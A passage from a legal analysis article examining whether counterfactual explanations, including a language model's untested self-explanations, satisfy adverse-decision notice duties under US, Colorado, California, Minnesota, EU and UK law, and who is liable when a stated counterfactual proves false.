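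|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,400 | $1,250 | yes |
| B | $1,400 | $1,400 | no |

If a language model sets the premiums, the insurer should rerun it for each customer to check whether the credit report made a difference. Asking the model would be quicker, but each wrong "no" could leave a customer without a notice the law requires.

Any duty insurers have to give reasons comes mainly from state law. More than a dozen states have laws based on the NAIC's Model Act 670, which covers insurance information and privacy. Under the model act, an insurer that refuses someone coverage must either give them the "specific reason or reasons" in writing or tell them that they can request written reasons. They can also ask which items of information support those reasons and which institutions supplied that information.

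Many states also have a law, based on a model from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, that covers insurers' use of credit information in home and car insurance. Insurers must name up to four factors that were the primary influences on an adverse decision, and general phrases such as "poor credit history" don't meet the requirement.

A tested counterfactual could satisfy the duty to give reasons under these laws, on much the same conditions as in credit. "We would have insured you if you'd had no at-fault accidents in the past three years" states the reason if the accidents were the only reason. It is incomplete if the insurer also counted a lapse in earlier coverage against the applicant. In either case, the explanation doesn't identify where the accident data came from, which the applicant may need to know to correct the record. An insurer that hasn't tested the counterfactual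 has no good basis for claiming that it has stated the reason.

The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which more than 20 states have adopted, doesn't create a new duty to give reasons for a decision. It restates that existing insurance laws, including any duty to give reasons, apply to decisions made with AI. States that adopt it also expect insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, with a process for notifying consumers that AI is in use.

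New York's *Insurance Circular Letter No. 7* (2024) is more demanding. An insurer that uses AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing must disclose the information behind an adverse decision and where that information came from. It can't excuse a vague explanation on the grounds that the vendor's algorithm is proprietary. Even a tested counterfactual would usually not meet the disclosure requirement, because it covers only the information that would have had to change for the decision to be different.

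### Colorado's new notice

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about hiring and insurance, as well as lending, housing, education, health care and essential public services. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in which an automated system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

An adverse outcome includes refusing or ending someone's access to an opportunity or service, or materially reducing it. Prices or terms also count if they are materially worse than those similar people get and are likely to limit or effectively deny access. Not interviewing the Denver applicant would be an adverse outcome, but a slightly higher price for a service might not be.

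The Act excludes tools used only to summarise, translate or draft information for human review. A model that only writes up a recruiter's own reasons would probably be excluded. The Act also excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody intends or configures them for these decisions and their usage policy prohibits such use. An employer that sets up a chatbot to score CVs could hardly rely on this second exclusion.

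Employers may find it hard to argue that a recruiter, not the model, made the decision. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules for the Act on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the rules presume a score or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. To rebut this presumption, the employer would need evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

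Within 30 days of a decision with an adverse outcome, the organisation must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct their data and to request human review.

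This list doesn't include reasons. On the Act's wording alone, the Denver employer could write "we have decided not to interview you; a language model scored your CV and a recruiter reviewed the score", and add the other two items. The tested sentence about five years' experience wouldn't replace any of the listed items, because it shows what would have changed the model's recommendation but not how much weight the employer gave it.

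### Does Colorado also require reasons?

The attorney general's office initially wanted the notice to include the reasons for the outcome. The August 11 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required an accurate and specific description of the "principal reason(s)". Citing "credit score and length of employment" would have been enough, but citing internal standards or policies would not. An organisation that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would have been in breach.

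The draft went further than US credit law in some ways. If a principal reason was an inference, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status from their job history and address, the notice had to identify both the inference and the data behind it. If the reason was a risk score, the notice had to disclose the score. If the reason was missing information, the notice had to state what else the organisation needed, such as five years of employment history. That last requirement is close to a counterfactual, although supplying the information wouldn't guarantee a better result.

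Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that advises employers, warned that employers wouldn't be able to use a vendor's tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor couldn't produce the principal reasons for an individual output. A vendor could use a language model to generate a reason for any output, but the draft required the explanation to be accurate. "Three years' experience" would not have met that standard without a re-run to support it.

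It is debatable whether the Act supports such a requirement. The 2024 law it replaced, SB 24-205, expressly required a statement of the "principal reason or reasons". The legislature left those words out of the new notice, which suggests that it meant to drop the duty. But it also told the attorney general to clarify the notice through rules, so that people get "meaningful and understandable information". A description of the system's role that gives no reasons may not achieve that. Because of the omission, though, an employer would still have a reasonable argument against a duty that exists only in the rules.

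The department revised the draft in October before adopting the final rules, so the August wording isn't binding. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the October version still went beyond the Act. In a comment summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill instead asked for reasons specific to each decision, so the October version may have required less than the August one. An employer should check the adopted text before assuming that it must give reasons or that it can omit them.

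If the adopted rules require principal reasons, a counterfactual has to meet roughly the same conditions as in a credit notice. A counterfactual such as "five years' experience" would be adequate only if lack of experience was the main reason for the rejection. If the rules don't require reasons, the employer can omit the counterfactual. The August draft allowed organisations to provide extra information, but everything they sent had to be accurate and not misleading. Under that wording, an employer could have added a tested counterfactual, but a false one could have made an otherwise adequate notice non-compliant.

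The August draft also had a gap that could have let an employer explain less if it bought a consumer report, such as a background check. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a system to choose 10 of 87 candidates for interview, relying partly on consumer reports. The other 77 get notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, with added information about the system and their rights, and the employer owes them nothing more. The federal notice contains no reasons, so they might never learn why they were not chosen. In another example, an employer that doesn't use consumer reports has to tell a software developer that she was denied a promotion because of her performance scores and technical assessment.

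Choosing 10 people from 87 also makes a counterfactual harder to test. Suppose the tenth-ranked candidate scored 78 and a rejected candidate scored 71. If the model scores each CV separately, a change that raises the rejected candidate's score to 79 would have gotten them an interview. If it ranks all 87 together, the employer has to rerun the ranking, because changing one CV might affect how the model ranks the others.

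### Correcting the data and asking for a person

After an adverse outcome, people in Colorado can ask how to obtain their personal data and correct factual errors in it, but they can't use this right to change opinions, predictions or scores. Thornhill gives the example of an applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the job requires twelve. Telling the applicant about the four months would help them find a mistake, but telling them only that the employer used "employment information" wouldn't. A tested counterfactual, such as "had your record shown twelve months' experience, we would have interviewed you", could also help them find it, while an untested one could send them to the wrong part of their record.

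They can also request human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The adopted rules specify when a company may decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, such as the CV, and must not simply defer to the system. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's limitations and the "principal factors" behind its output.

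So even if an employer doesn't have to send reasons to the applicant, it may need them for its own reviewer. The model's own counterfactual is a poor source of those reasons. The reviewer might read that three years' experience would have changed the decision, agree that the job needs an experienced supervisor, and uphold a rejection that depended on the applicant's address. Testing the counterfactual would correct the number of years but wouldn't reveal the effect of the address, so the employer should also rerun the CV with other details changed.

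The employer should do this promptly. The Act requires it to keep records for three years, and these may include the system's version number, but that number is of little use for re-runs once the vendor has withdrawn the version.

### When a federal notice is enough

Under section 6-1-1704(6), a lender doesn't have to send a separate Colorado letter if its federal adverse action notice contains what the Act requires. The lender can add a brief statement to that notice that an automated system influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and exercising the rights to correction and review.

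For an ordinary refusal, the federal deadline is no later than Colorado's. But if a counteroffer's worse terms count as an adverse outcome in Colorado, the lender has only 30 days from its decision instead of the federal 90.

AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, argued that even combining a federal notice with a Colorado disclosure takes substantial work, including changes to lending systems and staff training. It asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office offered only to use discretion and focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

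The combined notice doesn't relax the federal duty, so a counterfactual in it counts as a statement of reasons only if it would count as one in any other credit notice.

The Act treats most insurers as compliant in their insurance business because they are subject to Colorado's existing law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. Other insurers must send the new notice where it applies. An insurer that uses AI to hire its own staff has the same duties as any other employer.

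### California's narrower rules

California's rules on automated decision-making also apply from January 1, 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*. Under the definition that Mondaq quotes, California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules are also part of a privacy law that applies only to certain businesses and exempts much of the personal data that banks and other lenders hold.

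| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads the model's score, then decides | presumed to be covered | not covered if the recruiter understands the score, weighs other information and can overrule it |
| When the person gets an explanation | automatically, within 30 days of an adverse outcome | when they ask for one |
| What it must contain | the decision, the system's role and the person's rights | the system's logic, and how the business used the output |
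| Insurance decisions | covered, but most insurers count as compliant | not on the list of significant decisions |

In California, the explanation of the logic must enable the person to understand how the system processed their personal information to produce its output about them. Colorado's Act doesn't expressly require an explanation this individual, although a California business can withhold trade secrets. A tested counterfactual would help, because "at five years' experience, the system would have recommended an interview" describes how the system treated one fact about the applicant. It would rarely be enough alone, since it leaves out how the system treated everything else in the CV. The untested sentence would give the applicant a false account of the logic.

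### A right to know what would have changed the decision

Minnesota has come closer to requiring counterfactuals. Its Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 31, 2025, lets people question automated profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. They have a right to know the reason for the result and, if feasible, both "what actions the consumer might have taken to secure a different decision" and what they could do to get a different decision in future.

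A tested counterfactual could answer the question about the past if it concerns something the person could have done. The law separately requires the company to give the reason for its decision. The question about the future is harder to answer, because the company would have to consider whether the person can make the change and whether its model will have changed by the time they apply again. An untested counterfactual would be a weak answer to either question, and a company that can easily rerun its model would struggle to argue that finding a better one wasn't feasible.

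However, Minnesota's law doesn't protect people as job applicants or employees, and it exempts banks and insurance companies. It could apply to a large landlord that screens tenants with a language model. A rejected tenant could then ask why the landlord turned them down and what would have made it accept them.

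## What European and UK law requires

The European Union's top court has come close to approving counterfactuals as explanations. Its judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which applies to lenders, employers and insurers.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

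Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Neither article mentions principal reasons, so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has had to decide what this information must contain.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

A German loan applicant was refused credit after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it owed the applicant no explanation under Article 15(1)(h) because the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the CJEU disagreed (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have received no explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the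 score.

The same reasoning would probably apply to a vendor that sells a language model's assessments to banks. If a loan officer nearly always follows the assessment, the vendor may have to explain it, even though a person at the bank signs the refusal.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK insufficiently creditworthy.

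CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing any more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but in October 2019 the court found that this didn't explain the score and ruled against the agency. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court hearing the case asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

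The Vienna court had reason to doubt what the agency had told CK, because that information, which included a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, while the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert recommended giving CK her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check all this.

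On February 27, 2025, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, so that they can contest the result. Organisations have this duty even if their system is complex. But a formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, since most people couldn't understand it. A lender therefore couldn't comply by sending an applicant its prompt and a language model's billions of parameters.

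The agency also couldn't withhold an explanation just by invoking trade secrecy. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

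### What paragraph 62 says about counterfactuals

In paragraph 62, on credit profiling, the CJEU wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, similar to those Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

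The passage allows counterfactuals but doesn't require them. The CJEU left the decision to the Vienna court, and "inter alia" means other kinds of explanation could be acceptable. The paragraph is about profiling like the agency's credit assessment, so whether it applies to hiring is less certain.

A lender could argue that a counterfactual is enough by itself, because paragraph 62 applies the general standard to a particular kind of case. This argument is plausible for a simple scorecard with three or four inputs. It is harder to accept when the system used data that the counterfactual doesn't mention, because paragraph 61 requires the person to be able to understand which of their data was used. For example, an applicant who is told "Had your utilisation been 45%, we would have approved you" doesn't learn that the model also had their address.

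The wording of paragraph 62 also suggests that a one-sentence explanation is not enough. Telling someone "the extent" to which different data would have mattered could mean testing several changes and reporting the results, including changes to data the lender would prefer not to discuss.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

The Vienna court worried that a right to information would be useless if companies could give false information that no one could check. The CJEU answered that people can use the general right of access in Article 15 to check whether their personal data are correct. It added that if the agency's actual assessment differed from the result it reported to CK, the agency must explain how it reached the actual assessment.

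However, the CJEU didn't give CK a right to the expert's list of scores, or to any other means of testing the explanation herself. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) argues that the GDPR therefore gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Companies choose what to disclose, and they have an interest in reassuring people rather than helping them complain. Metikoš adds that explanation methods can contradict each other, and that overworked authorities may take a long time to settle disputes over trade secrets.

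Metikoš is right that people will struggle to prove an explanation false. But Metikoš's conclusion goes too far, because a false account of a decision doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied". The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain any information they need from an organisation. If a lender has kept the model version and the prompt, an authority could have the lender re-run the application at 60% utilisation and see whether the model still refuses it.

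### Could a lender send the model's own counterfactual?

No court appears to have ruled on a language model's explanation of its own decision, so the answer has to be inferred from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example is in Vienna. The model's explanation, "had your utilisation been 60%, I would have approved", shouldn't satisfy Article 15(1)(h), because the model would still have refused at 60%. If the model had happened to say 45%, the explanation would have been true, but the lender wouldn't have known that without re-running the model. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, including transparency. A model's unchecked prediction is poor evidence of how it reached its decision, even if the prediction turns out to be right.

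A tested counterfactual could be part of a sufficient answer. For example, the lender could write:

"A language model assessed your income, credit history, late payments, card utilisation and address. It recommended refusal, and we followed its recommendation without a separate review. We then tested changes to your application one at a time. The model would have recommended approval if your card utilisation had been 45%, or if your address had been in another district."

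The applicant learns from this which data the lender used, how it used the model and how much two of the data mattered. The lender would still have to explain the consequences of the processing and give the results for the other data where they help to explain the decision. Few lenders would want to send the last sentence, but without it the applicant can't see one of the best grounds for contesting the refusal.

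### The new right for borrowers

Borrowers now have a more specific right under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225). Consumer credit agreements had to comply with the new rules by November 20, 2026, according to BCLP's *The EU transparency revolution*. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details may vary.

Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer reads a language model's assessment, considers the rest of the file and decides independently, the decision may not be solely automated, but the assessment still involved automated processing.

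The borrower can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to express their own view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that "logic" could still mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. In earlier GDPR cases, an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights of the factors, while the CJEU's adviser in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the particular result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the adviser's view, since it gives people a right to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism. The directive's wording is so similar to the GDPR's that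 courts will probably apply the same standard, although they have had little chance to do so yet.

The directive also limits what lenders may consider. Article 18(3) requires them to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A home address doesn't obviously fit that description, so if a re-run with a different address leads to approval, the borrower may have both a better explanation and an argument that the assessment itself was unlawful.

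### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those used to recruit staff, assess creditworthiness, and price life and health insurance. The person affected can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

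Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right there. Article 86 will probably matter more in hiring, where a recruiter often makes the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. If a Berlin employer rejected an applicant on a model's recommendation, it might explain one main element of the decision by telling them, "If you had five years' experience, the system would have recommended an interview." The employer would still have to describe the system's role and any other main elements.

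It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026. The amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for these systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so an employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then.

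The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because the legislature could have postponed Article 86 and apparently didn't. An employer that wants to be safe should answer requests now.

### The UK's separate rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

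The old rule banned significant automated decisions, with exceptions. The new one generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards, though it keeps stricter limits on using sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply to significant decisions that are solely automated, meaning that there is "no meaningful human involvement" in them.

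The Act doesn't specify that this information must include reasons or a counterfactual. The UK also kept the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take account of recent CJEU judgments without having to follow them, so *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could still influence how they interpret this right.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the changes on March 31, 2026, with a new section on the safeguards (ICO, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The consultation closed on May 29, and the ICO plans to withdraw its previous guidance once the new version is final. A draft can't settle what the law requires, but relying on an untested counterfactual to meet the duty would be risky in any case, because a wrong figure could lead the applicant to contest the wrong thing.

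| Law | When it applies | What the organisation must explain | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | solely automated decisions, including some scores | the procedure and principles actually applied | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | credit assessments that involve automated processing | the assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | November 20, 2026 |
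| AI Act, Article 86 | decisions based on a high-risk system's output | the system's role and the decision's main elements | unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | decisions without meaningful human involvement | information about the decision | February 5, 2026 |

### Doubts about technical explanations

Several researchers doubt that the usual methods of explaining AI decisions can fulfil these rights. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

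Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper without telling people anything they can use. Górski compares the lender to a judge, who is expected to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, but not to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's conclusion. Górski therefore wants lenders to justify their decisions, not just describe how the software produced them.

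This would give borrowers something to contest, but it could make the problem with self-explanations worse, because a language model can easily generate a persuasive justification for a refusal that actually depended on the applicant's address. Górski accepts that language models could draft justifications but warns that they may produce false statements, and suggests adding a layer of logical rules based on expert knowledge. Even a sound justification wouldn't be enough under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* if it didn't match the procedure the lender actually applied. One solution is for a loan officer to reconsider the application and give reasons for the new decision, since those reasons could be both persuasive and true.

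Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even a true counterfactual can't show that a decision was wrong. Suppose a model refuses someone with 46% credit utilisation, and the counterfactual shows it would have approved them at 45%. If such similar applicants should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at 45%, in which case the refusal was right.

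Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the lender's method could have produced 20 equally good models, of which 13 would refuse the applicant and seven would approve. If refusal is correct, seven models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 13 are. A model chosen at random from the 20 therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant.
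- **Incorrect data.** If the lender recorded someone else's debts, and the model would approve the applicant with the correct figure, the refusal is hard to defend.
- **Evidence the model didn't consider.** A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay, for example.

The second kind of evidence depends on a counterfactual that the applicant, not the lender, chooses. The applicant supplies the correct figure, and re-running the model with that figure shows whether the decision changes. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

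### The case that counterfactuals can be enough

Other researchers are more optimistic. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that explainable AI is essential for meeting Article 22's transparency requirements. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation to help people interpret it, and derives the mathematical guarantees needed for counterfactuals about loans. Its legal analysis suggests these cards could help organisations comply with the AI Act.

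The best reply to Freiesleben and colleagues is that they expect too much of an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between enough evidence to overturn a decision and enough to trigger a review. A counterfactual can be enough for a review if it shows a serious possibility of error. Someone who learns "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" has good grounds to demand a review, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

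This is a convincing defence of the right counterfactual, but Huang and Grote acknowledge that people may not receive it, because the organisation can choose a different one. Testing one characteristic at a time isn't always enough either. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her CV if it came from a white woman or a Black man, but accept it from a white man. Five characteristics with one alternative each give 31 combinations to test.

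Huang and Grote disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues but propose a very similar solution. They would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The Vienna applicant could then enter a different address and see the refusal become an approval, without relying on the lender or the model for that information.

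## Who is liable when the stated counterfactual is false

Suppose the lender includes the model's untested figure in its notice: "If your utilisation had been 60% and everything else had been the same, we would have approved this application." The applicant pays $2,200 off their cards, which lowers their utilisation from 82% to 60%. They reapply four months later, and the lender refuses them again.

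The applicant may have two complaints: that the notice misstated the reasons for the first refusal, and that they lost money by relying on a false figure. A letter can justify one complaint without the other:

| Figure in the letter | Main causes of the refusal | Did it misstate the reasons? | Was the figure false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | utilisation | arguable | yes |
| 45% | utilisation and address | yes | no |
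| 60% | utilisation and address | yes | yes |

In the first row, the letter names the right factor, and US credit law doesn't require a figure. The lender could argue that it met its duty despite the wrong number. The applicant could reply that Regulation B requires reasons to describe the factors accurately, and that the letter implied 60% was acceptable under the model. This reply is stronger if the sentence was the lender's entire statement of reasons than if it followed a correct list of reasons.

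### Damages under credit law

A creditor that violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must pay the applicant's actual damages under 15 U.S.C. § 1691e. A court can add punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action, total punitive damages are capped at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth. Applicants who win also recover their costs and a reasonable lawyer's fee, and they normally have five years to sue.

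The applicant's actual damages may be small. They owed the $2,200 anyway, so paying it wasn't a loss. But if they paid a $220 penalty for withdrawing the money early from a retirement account and a $50 fee to reapply, they could claim $270. They might also claim the extra interest on a more expensive loan from another lender, but they would have to show that if they had known the correct figure of 45%, they would have found $3,700 and got the cheaper loan.

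Actual damages under the Act can include injury to credit reputation and mental anguish, as well as financial loss. A federal appeals court held this in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), where a lender had told a car buyer that his credit references were insufficient. The court found this reason misleading or, at best, too vague.

The applicant's spending may also help them sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people need a concrete injury to sue there, even if a company has broken a statute. This applicant can point to the $270, but someone who threw the letter away might not have a concrete injury.

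The cap on punitive damages in class actions reduces what a lender can owe per person when it gets many notices wrong. Suppose a lender sends 330 people a false figure. If they all sued separately and won the maximum, the punitive damages would total $3.3 million. In a class action, they would total at most $500,000, or about $1,500 per person. If the lender's net worth were $20 million, the cap would be $200,000, or about $600 per person. Courts can award much less, and must consider how often the lender failed to comply and whether it did so intentionally.

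### Could the lender call it an inadvertent error?

Regulation B excuses a faulty notice if the fault was an inadvertent error. Section 1002.2(s) defines this as a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that the creditor shows was unintentional and happened despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors". The official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* gives calculation errors and computer malfunctions as examples, and excludes errors of legal judgement.

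The lender would say that it didn't mean to send a false figure and that a computer produced it. But the model was working as language models normally do when it generated a plausible prediction that was wrong. Even if a court accepted this as an electronic error, the lender would have to show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. A lender that never re-ran the altered application would find that hard, particularly since published experiments show that these figures are often false.

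A lender that tested the figure properly could probably rely on the defence if, for example, 59 re-runs confirmed 45% but a software fault then printed "54%" in the letter. But a lender has made an error of legal judgement if it sent a true counterfactual because it wrongly believed that any true counterfactual satisfies the duty to give reasons.

A lender that discovers an inadvertent error in a notice must also correct it as soon as possible. The applicant's second refusal should prompt the lender to check the first letter. If the model was wrong about this applicant, the lender has reason to check the letters it sent to others.

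The Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB interpretation in good faith, even if the CFPB later withdraws it. But none of the official comments on reasons approves an untested statement from a model, so this defence is unlikely to help a lender that relied on one.

### Notices based on credit reports

If the lender relied on a credit report, it may also have broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example by letting the language model guess which factors had lowered the applicant's credit score. If the violation was wilful, the applicant can generally recover either actual damages or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages (15 U.S.C. § 1681n).

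However, a later amendment largely removed this remedy for adverse action notices. Under section 1681m(h)(8) of the U.S. Code (2022), the Act's rules on private damages "shall not apply to any failure by any person to comply with this section", and enforcement is left to government agencies. Most courts have read "this section" to mean all of section 1681m, which includes the duty to disclose the key factors. A lender that maintained reasonable procedures to comply has a defence even against an agency.

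Job applicants are in a better position in one respect. They can still sue an employer that rejects them without first giving them a copy of the background check, because that duty is in section 1681b. They can also sue a consumer reporting agency that doesn't follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, which is one reason it matters whether vendors of AI scores count as such agencies.

### Deception and the Earnest settlement

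The false figure may also be deceptive under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The company does not have to intend to deceive. The statement "If your utilisation had been 60%, we would have approved this application" fits the FTC's definition well, since many applicants would pay down their cards because of it.

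Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, and it has no authority over banks. The CFPB and bank regulators enforce similar rules. Consumers can sue under most states' deception laws, but some of these laws exempt banks. In Massachusetts, a consumer who wins can recover double or triple damages if the violation was wilful or knowing. But if the same act breaks both the federal credit law and a state law, section 1691d(e) requires the applicant to choose which one to claim damages under.

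Massachusetts has already treated inaccurate notices as deceptive. In July 2025, Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its underwriting, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The payment covered several allegations, including discrimination against Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, so it doesn't show how much a lender would pay for a false reason alone.

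The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the notices allegedly came to give inaccurate reasons. Employees who declined an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu left out factors that Earnest's models used, such as the default rate at the applicant's college. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked another one.

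Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application without knowing how that model had reached its decision. The attorney general alleged that the inaccurate notices violated federal credit law and were unfair and deceptive because they kept people from understanding their creditworthiness.

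Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. At least one of its models was a simple scorecard with factors and weights chosen by people, so the case did not involve a language model explaining itself. But the remedy would apply directly to a language model, because it requires Earnest to have methods to confirm the accuracy of "each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". A lender couldn't meet that standard by testing a sample of its model's explanations and finding that most were true.

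In *No AI Law?* (2025), Metrey sees the settlement as part of a trend towards holding lenders accountable for what their AI systems produce, regardless of intent. Regulators have also taken action against lenders over false reasons that people gave deliberately. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023) reports a CFPB consent order of November 8, 2023 against a major bank over inaccurate reasons, among other violations. The bank was Citibank, and the CFPB found that its employees had refused credit card applicants they believed to be Armenian American and hidden this behind false reasons.

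### Air Canada's chatbot

The applicant's other possible claim is negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. A Canadian tribunal applied this to a chatbot's statements in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow this. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page of the website that stated the policy.

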